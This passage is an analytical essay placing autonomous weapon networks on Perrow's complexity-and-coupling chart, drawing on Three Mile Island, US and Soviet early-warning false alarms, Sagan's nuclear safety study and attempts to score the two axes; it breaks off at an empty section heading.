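# Where autonomous weapon networks fall on Perrow's chart of complexity and coupling

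## What do the two axes of Perrow's chart measure?

Normal accident theory explains why certain technologies have serious accidents that good design and careful staff cannot rule out. The American sociologist Charles Perrow began work on it in 1979, when he wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and published the full theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He traced such accidents to two properties of a system: how unpredictably its parts interact, and how fast and directly a failure in one part spreads to others. He drew a chart with these properties as its axes and placed about two dozen technologies and organisations on it, from the post office to space missions.

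Perrow's chart does not include autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human approval once activated. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) and *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), both extend his theory to these weapons, arguing that careful design can make accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them. How far that argument applies to a given weapon depends on where the weapon falls on the chart, and therefore on what the axes measure.

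### Interactive complexity

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, hidden or not quickly understood. At the other end of the axis are linear systems, whose parts interact in an expected, visible sequence. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999 edition) uses both terms in a technical sense. It classes the production of F-16 fighter planes as linear, though far from simple, and universities as complex, despite their having little advanced technology. An interaction outside the normal run of work can still be linear if its effects are obvious, as when a crane operator sees the hook give way above a boiler.

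Perrow used an accident on the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* as an example of a complex interaction. On its way up the Mississippi, the ship grazed a submerged wreck, which cut the hull where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The cargo affected the engines because they were close together, although no designer had connected them.

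Proximity heads the list of characteristics that Perrow gives in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001), where each mark of a complex system has a linear opposite:

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Parts close to one another | Parts kept apart in space |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions |
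| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Multiple, interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding |

A common-mode connection is a part or condition on which several others depend, so that one failure disables them all. Scharre recounts that at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid supply and the resulting tsunami flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators. Engineers usually guard against failure by adding backups, but Perrow cites the nuclear safety writer E. W. Hagen's finding that the added equipment is itself a main source of common-mode failures. In a feedback loop, a disturbance can travel back upstream, as when a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one. Information is indirect when operators have to infer the state of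 the system from instruments that measure something else.

Perrow treats complexity and coupling as matters of degree. Even the systems he calls complex have mostly linear interactions and only a few complex ones. He gives no weights for combining the eight characteristics into a score, so placing a system on the chart depends heavily on judgement.

### Coupling

A tightly coupled system has little slack in time, sequence or resources, so what happens in one part quickly and directly affects others. UNIDIR quotes a definition of Perrow's in which there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items". A loosely coupled system has enough delay, spare capacity or alternative routes to absorb a failure or let someone correct it.

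Perrow's marks of tight coupling mostly concern what people can still do once something has gone wrong. The process cannot be delayed, its steps must happen in a fixed order, and only one method leads to the goal. There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Buffers, backups and substitutes exist only where designers planned for them, whereas people can often improvise them in a loosely coupled system. Improvisation is occasionally possible in a tightly coupled system too. After the Three Mile Island accident, staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling a core, and one of them ran for days.

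Coupling is easiest to grasp as a length of time. In his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow compares how long the steam generators of different reactors take to boil dry once their water supply fails. In the design used at Three Mile Island, it could take two or three minutes, while in two rival designs it took 15 and 30 minutes. Coupling can also change over a technology's life. In air traffic control, it loosened as separation rules and narrow routes put more room between aircraft, which left more time before one mistake could lead to another.

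The axes are not wholly independent. In the 1981 article Perrow still wrote of "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'" parts as if the two were the same thing. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity, since a system with many close links has more ways for its parts to interact unexpectedly. But some systems have one property without the other, which is why the chart has four quadrants.

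### The four quadrants

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When a dam fails, engineers can understand what is happening and may still be unable to stop it, because the failure of one part brings down others. Lives then depend on warning people. Perrow contrasts the Vaiont dam in Italy, where there was no warning and 3,000 people died, with the Grand Teton dam in the United States, where a few hours' notice limited the deaths to a handful.

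On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end, and the line can stop for repairs. A university has many unexpected interactions, and even values them, but it has plenty of slack: another teacher can take over a class, students can take courses in a different order, and a dean can retract a bad decision.

In the nuclear plant, interactions are hidden and there is very little time to respond. That puts it in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant, where Perrow expects system accidents, accidents caused by the unanticipated interaction of several failures. He also placed nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning on the complex side of the chart.

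### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island heated water in a sealed loop under high pressure. Steam generators transferred this heat to a separate loop, whose steam drove the turbine. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, with the plant close to full power, the pumps that fed the second loop stopped. According to Perrow, the probable trigger was a faulty check valve that let water into the equipment for purifying the loop. The turbine shut down automatically, and the reactor did the same seconds later. But a core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, and the plant still had to remove it.

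The emergency feedwater pumps started as intended, but closed valves blocked the flow. Staff had shut the valves for a test two days earlier and had apparently not reopened them, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown they were closed. Nobody noticed for eight minutes. Meanwhile, the pressure in the reactor's own loop had risen and opened a relief valve on the pressuriser, the tank that regulates that pressure. The relief valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

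The control room indicator showed this valve as closed. Scharre attributes this to a malfunctioning light. In Perrow's more troubling account, the light worked as built but showed only whether the signal to close the valve had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. A hot drain pipe might have revealed the leak, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the staff had grown used to high temperature readings there.

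The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in the core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, explains in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so it had no level gauge, and staff relied on the level in the pressuriser instead. As water in the core turned to steam, it pushed more water into the pressuriser and raised that level. The operators had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill up, because that could damage the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that had started automatically. Yet the low pressure in the core suggested that it was losing water. Even an official of Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, called the behaviour of the indicators mysterious.

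The core overheated and more than half of it melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that prevented a worse outcome. The radioactive releases were small, and the NRC found no detectable effects on health.

Perrow counts four failures in this sequence. Three had happened before, and he thinks the staff would have easily handled any of the four if it had occurred on its own. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, lists six human, design and mechanical failures. On either count the harm came from the combination, which makes this a system accident in Perrow's sense. A component failure accident, by contrast, comes from one failure, or from several linked in an expected sequence. For example, a pump breaks, a backup takes over or fails to, and everyone can see why. Babcock & Wilcox argued that Three Mile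 Island was a component failure accident because a valve had stuck, the plant had the means to deal with it, and the operators had not followed the correct procedure.

An earlier incident complicates that defence. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. But Davis-Besse was running at about nine per cent of its capacity, which gave the staff time to find the fault and bypass the valve before the core was damaged. Coupling therefore depends on how people run a system as well as how engineers built it.

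Davis-Besse was also one of several warnings. By Perrow's count, this type of valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had described the dynamics of the accident in a report that reached the NRC in 1977. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, concludes that management failures, especially in passing on information, explain the accident well enough and that it was not a normal accident. Perrow had already answered this kind of objection in 1981. He argued that warnings stand out only afterwards, from a mass of others that came to nothing, and that the new instructions that followed the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months. His point about hindsight is fair, but it does not fully answer the objection. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, defines a normal accident as one in which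 everyone tries very hard to play safe, and he had conceded in the encyclopedia entry that the company running Three Mile Island did not appear to have tried very hard. The accident is still a good demonstration of how hidden interactions defeat competent people, but it is weaker evidence that such accidents are inevitable.

### What "normal" means

Perrow calls an accident "normal" when it comes from a vulnerability that belongs to the system itself, even if such accidents are very rare. He compares it to dying, which is normal for all of us and happens to each of us once. Catastrophes are rarer still, because they need further conditions, such as a spark, an unlucky wind or a sleeping town nearby. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same potential but did not lead to a disaster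 on that scale.

Perrow applied the label "system accident" strictly. He excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima because people had made large, avoidable mistakes or ignored warnings. Writers on weapons are less strict. Scharre uses Fukushima to illustrate a cause of normal accidents, and UNIDIR cites Chernobyl as an example of catastrophic failure in complex, tightly coupled systems. Most accidents in such systems, as in others, are component failures, so a disaster in one is not necessarily a system accident.

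### Central or local control

Perrow also used the two axes to consider who should control a system. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast in a fixed order and only the top of the organisation has a view of the whole. In complex systems, control needs to be local, because the people closest to the equipment have the best chance of making sense of small failures that interact in odd ways. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both kinds of control, and Perrow thought it difficult and perhaps impossible to have them at once. He found that risky systems in practice erred towards centralisation, which designers and managers tend to prefer. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient.

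The rival view, high reliability theory, holds that some organisations run hazardous systems safely through training, learning and shared priorities. Its advocates believe that a strong safety culture can combine the two kinds of control. Dulac and colleagues reply that the organisations these researchers studied, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers in peacetime, were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled, so their success does not resolve Perrow's dilemma.

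### Terms for autonomous weapons

Scharre distinguishes three modes of weapon control by what a human operator can still approve or stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only after a person approves. A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a human watches and can stop it. When a weapon is fully autonomous, nobody can observe it and intervene in time.

The official US definition is slightly different. It counts supervised weapons as autonomous too, because they can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition comes from the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current version dates from January 2023, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The vocabulary is still unsettled. An update of the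 directive was pending in July 2026, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said that people routinely conflate these terms.

For Scharre, the practical difference between the modes is how long a failure lasts before it is corrected. A right to intervene does not guarantee a quick correction. The operators at Three Mile Island could have closed a backup valve at any moment, but they took more than two hours because they did not know they needed to.

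A weapon also usually works as part of a weapon network, a set of weapons, sensors, communication links, software and operators that exchange data and act on it together. UNIDIR points out that an autonomous weapon may be complex and tightly coupled in itself or may be part of a larger system that is. Perrow came to think that his theory best suited single, hard-wired systems, and that such systems might be only loosely coupled to one another. The same missile can therefore fall in one quadrant by itself and in another as part of its network.

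## Where did Perrow and Sagan put nuclear weapons and early warning?

Perrow's chart has three military entries: nuclear weapons accidents, military early warning and military adventures. In the version printed in *Accidents, Normal*, nuclear weapons accidents are well inside the complex, tightly coupled quadrant, along with nuclear plants and space missions. Early warning is in the same quadrant but much lower, just above the middle of the coupling axis. Military adventures are in the complex but loosely coupled quadrant, with universities. The axes have no scale, so small differences in position mean little.

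The entries assume different system boundaries. The system for nuclear weapons accidents is a bomb or missile, its carrier and the people who handle it during everyday storage, transport and alert duty. Early warning covers the sensors, computers and command posts that would report a missile attack. A military adventure is a whole campaign or expedition. Judging by his criteria, Perrow probably set it apart because commanders can usually postpone an operation, send a different unit or withdraw, even though campaigns are full of surprises.

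In 2001 Perrow also named missile defences in outer space among the new risky systems, alongside global financial markets and genetic engineering. He did not place them on the chart.

### Accidents with the weapons themselves

Borrie's *A Limit to Safety* describes two accidents that show what the nuclear weapons entry covers. In 1961 two four-megaton bombs fell from a B-52 bomber over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One began its detonation sequence, and a single low-voltage switch stopped it after every other safety system failed. In 1980 a technician dropped a tool into the silo of a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas. The tool bounced, pierced the missile's skin and caused a fuel leak. The missile exploded, but its warhead did not detonate.

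Goldsboro fits Perrow's quadrant well because an aircraft accident started to arm a bomb. Damascus is a less obvious fit. A dropped tool caused a leak and then an explosion, and the people on the site understood what was happening but could not stop it. By Perrow's strict definition, that is closer to a component failure accident, and the silo was more like one of his dams than like Three Mile Island.

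### How early warning screened false alarms

The US warning system of around 1980 used infrared satellites to detect the heat of a missile's motor and ground radars to then track the missile in flight, so staff could check one against the other. The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate in Maryland. These three posts also received some satellite and radar data directly.

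When something suspicious appeared, duty officers at the four posts held a telephone conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes three levels of conference. The lowest was the missile display conference, of which there were 1,544 routine ones in 1979 and 78 more to evaluate a possible threat to North America. The next level, the threat assessment conference, brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and allowed first steps to protect the forces. The senators counted four in 1979 and 1980. The highest level, the missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

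Perrow discussed this arrangement in his book's chapter on space, weapons and DNA. According to a summary by the software developer Dan Bricklin, which the blogger iang reprinted in *Normal Accident Theory* (2004), Perrow used it as an example of independent, redundant systems that give operators a lot of information. There were several false alarms a day, mostly from weather or birds, and officers quickly dismissed most of them because other sensors showed nothing. Operators at Three Mile Island had no similar way to cross-check what was happening in the core. This difference helps explain why Perrow put early warning so much lower on his chart than the nuclear plant.

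### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the false alarm to software that simulated an attack, which was being used to test NORAD's computers and had somehow passed into the live display. It calls the usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion, and reports that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

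Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) that officers at SAC and the Pentagon had seen anomalies within 60 seconds. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the warning spurious in less than six minutes. According to Bricklin's summary of Perrow, it took two minutes to suspect the alarm was false and six to certify that it was, while preparing a counterstrike in a submarine-launched attack would take ten.

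By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Accounts differ about the missiles. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, and Bricklin's summary says US missiles were on low-level alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered higher alert measures for any nuclear forces. These accounts may all be true if the warning reached the crews without an order to act on it.

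Brown found the episode largely reassuring. The system, he wrote, "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way".

### The faulty chip of June 1980

Seven months later, the trouble came from a test of the telephone lines. To confirm that the circuits worked, NORAD continually sent the other command posts messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip in the machine that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, adds that the messages had none of the standard protections against transmission errors. NORAD's staff also had no display of what they were sending.

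This is interactive complexity of the kind Perrow described. One machine served all the other command posts, and a routine check of the lines could turn into a report of an attack. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, has reconstructed the alarm of 3 June from declassified documents:

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
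| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| About 2:29 | SAC's display clears; crews turn off the engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference |
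| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Borning says the alert ended after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, but the declassified documents better support 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater say that all the command posts soon concluded that the data were wrong, and that the duty officer called the second conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig thinks this account is too generous and sees no good reason why the officers could not have ended the alarm much earlier. The Pacific Command's aircraft took off as a result of the second conference.

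NORAD then ran the same equipment again to try to reproduce the fault, which recurred on 6 June. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, although the staff had good reason to suspect the display. SAC kept the crews on alert for 13 minutes after the telephone conference ended.

### Tight coupling or useful slack?

If the system includes everything from the sensors to a president's decision to launch, these alarms show that it had slack in peacetime. None got past the second of three conferences. Starting a bomber's engines was reversible, and Hart and Goldwater stress that senior leaders had to take many more steps before any aircraft could leave on an attack mission.

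The system as a whole could stop the false report before it reached the president, but the smaller system running from SAC's display to its bomber crews was tightly coupled. About two minutes after the first false reading, the crews had orders to start their engines. SAC had phoned NORAD and, by the senators' account, heard that there was no sign of a launch, but the duty officer's instructions were to alert the force on any indication of attack.

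The independent sensors and the conferences do not in themselves make early warning loosely coupled, because designers built them in deliberately, and Perrow counts such buffers as a mark of tight coupling. The way officers recognised the false data in June 1980 is better evidence of loose coupling, because it relied partly on judgement on the spot. They noticed that the numbers jumped about, followed no plausible pattern, differed from post to post and had no support from the sensors. In November 1979 the attack looked realistic, and the comparison with the sensors mattered much more.

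The slack also depends on where a missile is launched. On 3 October 1979 a falling rocket body set off a radar warning of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, took the call. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", which was less time than the six minutes officers needed in November.

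Perrow's placement of early warning just above the middle is therefore reasonable for detecting a distant attack in peacetime, but it would be too low in a crisis. Drawing on Paul Bracken's work on alerts, Borning treats US and Soviet forces as one interacting system. He argues that this system has enough human checks to absorb a few errors in calm times, but becomes more tightly coupled when both sides are on alert and officers are less willing to attribute a warning to computer error.

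Some of the weaknesses were easy to remove. After June 1980, NORAD changed the format of its test messages, gave its staff a display of outgoing messages, and built a separate test facility to keep simulated attacks off the live system. SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the failures of November and June were preventable. It later testified that fixing the problems caused by a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures cost more than $16 million. These repairs made the system more linear, but Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday produce another false alert.

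### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of US nuclear forces to test normal accident theory against high reliability theory. He chose a case that looked difficult for Perrow. The armed forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and an obvious reason to put safety first, and decades had passed without an accidental nuclear war. Sagan compared the theories' predictions with the archives. In the table that Borrie reproduces from the book, high reliability theory predicts that backups make a system safer and that organisations learn from their accidents, while normal accident theory predicts that backups add hidden interactions and that denial and faulty reporting cripple learning.

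Several of Sagan's cases come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California were fitting nuclear warheads to Atlas missiles, except for one due for a test flight. The base launched that missile on 26 October as planned, with no further orders from Washington. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) recounts from Sagan's book that senior leaders were closely watching the missiles in Cuba at the time and did not know about the launch.

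The night before, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, had shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. On 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. A test tape had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the result for an attack.

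Volk Field is good evidence of interactive complexity because no designer meant a fence in Minnesota to affect nuclear-armed aircraft in Wisconsin. Moorestown matters more for the argument about learning. Test data caused a false warning on a live system there during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the same thing happened at NORAD 17 years later.

The crash at Thule in Greenland supports Sagan's argument about backups, because a bomber meant to help prevent a false warning could have caused one. Thule had one of the main early warning radars, and SAC kept a B-52 circling nearby so that, if contact with the base failed, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or a communications line had broken. On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out on board and the bomber crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs. Their conventional explosives went off and scattered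 plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been one, Sagan argued, NORAD would have lost the radar and the aircraft at the same moment and had evidence of a nuclear detonation, much as in a Soviet attack.

Sagan also added two elements to Perrow's theory, bounded rationality and group interests, and Perrow welcomed both in *Accidents, Normal*. Bounded rationality is the limited ability of people and organisations to foresee and process events, especially when staff keep changing and problems arrive at awkward times. Group interests matter because the many organisations in nuclear defence had goals that competed with safety. Sagan found that these goals made training ineffective and often kept the organisations from learning lessons. Borrie gives the example of the US Air Force, which in the 1970s resisted extra safety measures for existing warheads because it wanted to spend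 the money on new weapons. With these additions, the theory explains why small failures keep occurring as well as how they combine. But the chart doesn't capture the additions, since an organisation can have poor incentives in any quadrant.

### The war that did not happen

None of these incidents started a war, and several informed observers conclude that the safeguards worked. Hart and Goldwater argued that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the false data. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), says no false alarm in 50 years led to a loss mostly because these systems were engineered very conservatively. GAO, however, later testified that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

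Sagan replied that the burden of proof belongs with those who expect nuclear weapons to stay safe indefinitely, and that they should not rely on "a perfect safety record that never really existed" (quoted in Borrie). This is a good answer to anyone who infers safety from the absence of disaster. Perrow expects system accidents to be rare, so a few decades without one is weak evidence against him. But near misses are not conclusive evidence for him either, because in most of these cases somebody noticed the mistake in time, which high reliability theory would also predict. Sagan's evidence is strong on interactive complexity and weaker on tight coupling.

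### The Soviet record

Sagan studied US forces, and *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) allows a comparison with the Soviet side. The Soviet record is fragmentary and comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, but some of the incidents look very similar to the US ones. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official and did not tell headquarters. The simulated attack from China set off an alarm at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. An army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. In March 1979 another Soviet system treated calibration data as a real US missile.

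The best-known case is the alarm of September 1983, when software misread satellite data in difficult lighting and reported several US missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Podvig thinks popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war somewhat exaggerate the danger, since other command centres would probably have recognised the error too, and Soviet procedure did not call for a launch on warning alone.

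That procedure gave the Soviet system most of its slack. In peacetime its forces physically could not carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a preliminary command that opened the communication channels, and would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory to confirm the attack. Planners could accept the delay because they expected enough missiles to survive. They had rejected launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads explode, partly because their radars could not give them enough time.

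Operators also distrusted their equipment, which helped in the mid-1970s when a malfunction sent about thirty missile force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one centre obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake.

Podvig still concludes, citing Perrow, that nuclear command and control appears to be complex and tightly coupled. His evidence supports complexity better than tight coupling. Soviet warning technology was unreliable and produced the same sort of unplanned interactions as the American system, but a false alarm was unlikely to cause a launch. The main reason was a decision to wait for confirmation of an attack before retaliating, which a government can reverse without changing its radars. Since 2020 Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile attack as a condition that could allow nuclear use. Podvig thinks the older procedures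 probably remain in place, but a move to launch on warning would end the wait for confirmation and put Russian early warning much higher on the chart.

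## How is a weapon network scored, and what counts as one system?

Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgement, so nobody else can be sure of reproducing his placements, and they are not entirely consistent. *Accidents, Normal* opens with a list of complex and tightly coupled systems that includes air transport, with its traffic control and airfields, but the chart on the next page puts airways on the linear side and lists aircraft separately on the complex side.

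Other experts have disagreed about the same systems. In their dispute with high reliability researchers over air traffic control, Dulac and colleagues point out that controllers work in separate sectors with limited handoffs, and that the researchers themselves described the staff as having nearly full technical knowledge. The two sides describe the work similarly and differ mostly over where it belongs on the chart. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Hopkins complained that Perrow's concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear what the theory covers.

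### Attempts to measure the axes

Frederick Wolf tried to replace judgement with a number when he tested Perrow's theory on oil refineries, first in a doctoral dissertation and then in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). Sammarco describes the method in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), and knew of no earlier attempt. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes that link them, and the points where these join and where staff control flow, pressure and temperature. He used the number of each, along with knowledge of the refining process, to calculate an index of the maximum number of states the plant could be in.

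Such an index rises steeply as a plant grows. Ten valves that can each be open or shut have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Wolf found that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions, as Perrow's theory predicts. But a plant with more units and pipes also has more equipment that can leak, so the result alone does not separate the effect of complexity from the effect of size. A count of releases also does not separate system accidents from component failures, which are far more common.

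In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied a sample of 70 US refineries between 1993 and 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01) between the resources available to a refinery and how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. He concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. By the same reasoning, two air defence batteries of the same design could differ in coupling because one has fewer operators or spare missiles.

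John Sammarco, an engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, worked on computer systems partly because mines had begun to use driverless vehicles and other computerised machines. He mapped a system's specified requirements, with a dot for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable depended on another. He then counted features of the map that correspond to Perrow's signs of complexity. For example, many arrows leaving a dot indicate a common-mode connection, because many other variables depend on that one.

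Sammarco also measured cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the map. For a simple connected map, it equals the number of arrows minus the number of dots, plus two. Four dots in a chain have three arrows, which gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. His more tangled example has four dots but seven arrows, which gives 7 − 4 + 2 = 5.

Sammarco tested whether such counts matched people's experience by asking 32 volunteers from his institute to operate a simulated office lighting system. It had sensors for movement, daylight and the door, and both automatic and manual controls. Everyone carried out three sets of tasks on a more complex version and on a simpler one, and half the group followed a different order. They rated how predictable, observable and usable the system was from 1 to 5, and Sammarco combined these ratings with notes by observers who did not know the study's purpose. He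 discarded the data of four volunteers whose ratings were almost uniformly high and did not match the observers' notes.

The more complex version was much harder to predict. Its median predictability scores for the three sets of tasks were between 2.4 and 2.7, compared with 4.3 to 5.0 for the simpler version. Five of Sammarco's 15 measures correlated with the volunteers' experience above his low threshold of 0.25. The strongest correlation was 0.54, for a form of cyclomatic complexity.

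Sammarco's measures cover only three of the 13 attributes he found in Perrow's theory, and all three belong to interactive complexity, so he did not measure coupling. The study used one system and a fairly uniform group of volunteers, and it included no accidents. Sammarco acknowledges that the measures cannot predict outcomes and might not work for other systems.

A more basic problem is that a map of requirements contains only the connections designers intended, while Perrow was most concerned with unintended ones. A diagram of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* would have shown no connection from the cargo to the engines. Wolf's and Sammarco's methods can help compare two refineries or two versions of the same software, but they provide no common scale for comparing a refinery with a drone swarm.

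### Are the axes independent?

The overlap between the axes is also a serious problem for a full score. Dulac and colleagues observe that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. Suppose an army connects a radar directly to a missile launcher, replacing an officer who used to read the radar and telephone the launch crew. The connection tightens coupling by removing the minute in which the officer could have spotted a mistake. It also adds complexity by giving a fault in the radar's software a new route to the launcher. A careless scorer would count this one design decision as two separate pieces of evidence. Perrow's own lists overlap in a similar way, since limited substitutions appear as a mark of both complexity and tight coupling.

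Complexity and coupling are still worth scoring separately, because a dam is tightly coupled without being complex, and Wolf's second study suggests that money and staffing can change coupling while the pipes stay the same. But if tightening a system usually makes it more complex, many systems will lie near the diagonal from the linear, loosely coupled corner to the complex, tightly coupled one. A place in that dangerous corner therefore gives less information than two independent measurements would.

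Dulac and colleagues also object that Perrow considered only accidents that begin with failures. Parts that all work as designed can still interact unsafely. This matters for weapons because a missile that hits the wrong aircraft may have worked as designed.

### Eight questions

There is no proper scale, so the best way to place systems consistently is to ask the same questions about each one. The eight questions below condense Perrow's two lists and adapt them to weapons. They are not Perrow's own, and nobody has tested them against accident records. A "yes" moves a system towards the complex end of the first axis or the tight end of the second.

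| Axis | Short name | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Shared parts | Could one fault or wrong input disable or mislead several parts at once? |
| Complexity | Feedback | Can an effect travel back to an earlier step, or can separate controls interfere with one another? |
| Complexity | Indirect information | Do operators have to infer what is happening from signs that measure something else? |
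| Complexity | Limited understanding | Can the system behave in ways that its operators cannot explain at the time? |
| Coupling | No delay | Would pausing the process make it fail or cause harm? |
| Coupling | Fixed method | Do the steps have to follow one order, with no other way to reach the goal? |
| Coupling | No slack | Does the system lack spare equipment, staff or substitutes that people could improvise? |
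| Coupling | Fast spread | Does a failure do its harm before people can notice, understand and stop it? |

Limited substitutions count only towards coupling here, under "no slack", to avoid scoring them twice. The last question follows Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's book, which explains that a system is not tightly coupled if everything in it happens slowly "on the scale of human thinking times". A person may need far longer to understand a result than the few seconds a computer needs to check it.

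As a rough guide, three or four "yes" answers on an axis put a system towards the complex or tight end, two put it near the middle, and one or none puts it towards the linear or loose end. The reasons behind the answers matter more than the count, since one very strong "yes" may outweigh three weak ones. A question that nobody has the evidence to answer should count as unknown, because counting it as a "no" would make secret systems look safe.

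The questions give sensible results for Perrow's clearest cases. The answer is "yes" to nearly all the questions for a nuclear plant at full power and to very few for an assembly line. This only checks the wording, since the questions come from Perrow's own lists. The answers can also change with how people run a system. At Davis-Besse, the reactor was running at low power, so the answer to "fast spread" was "no".

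### When does a failure become an accident?

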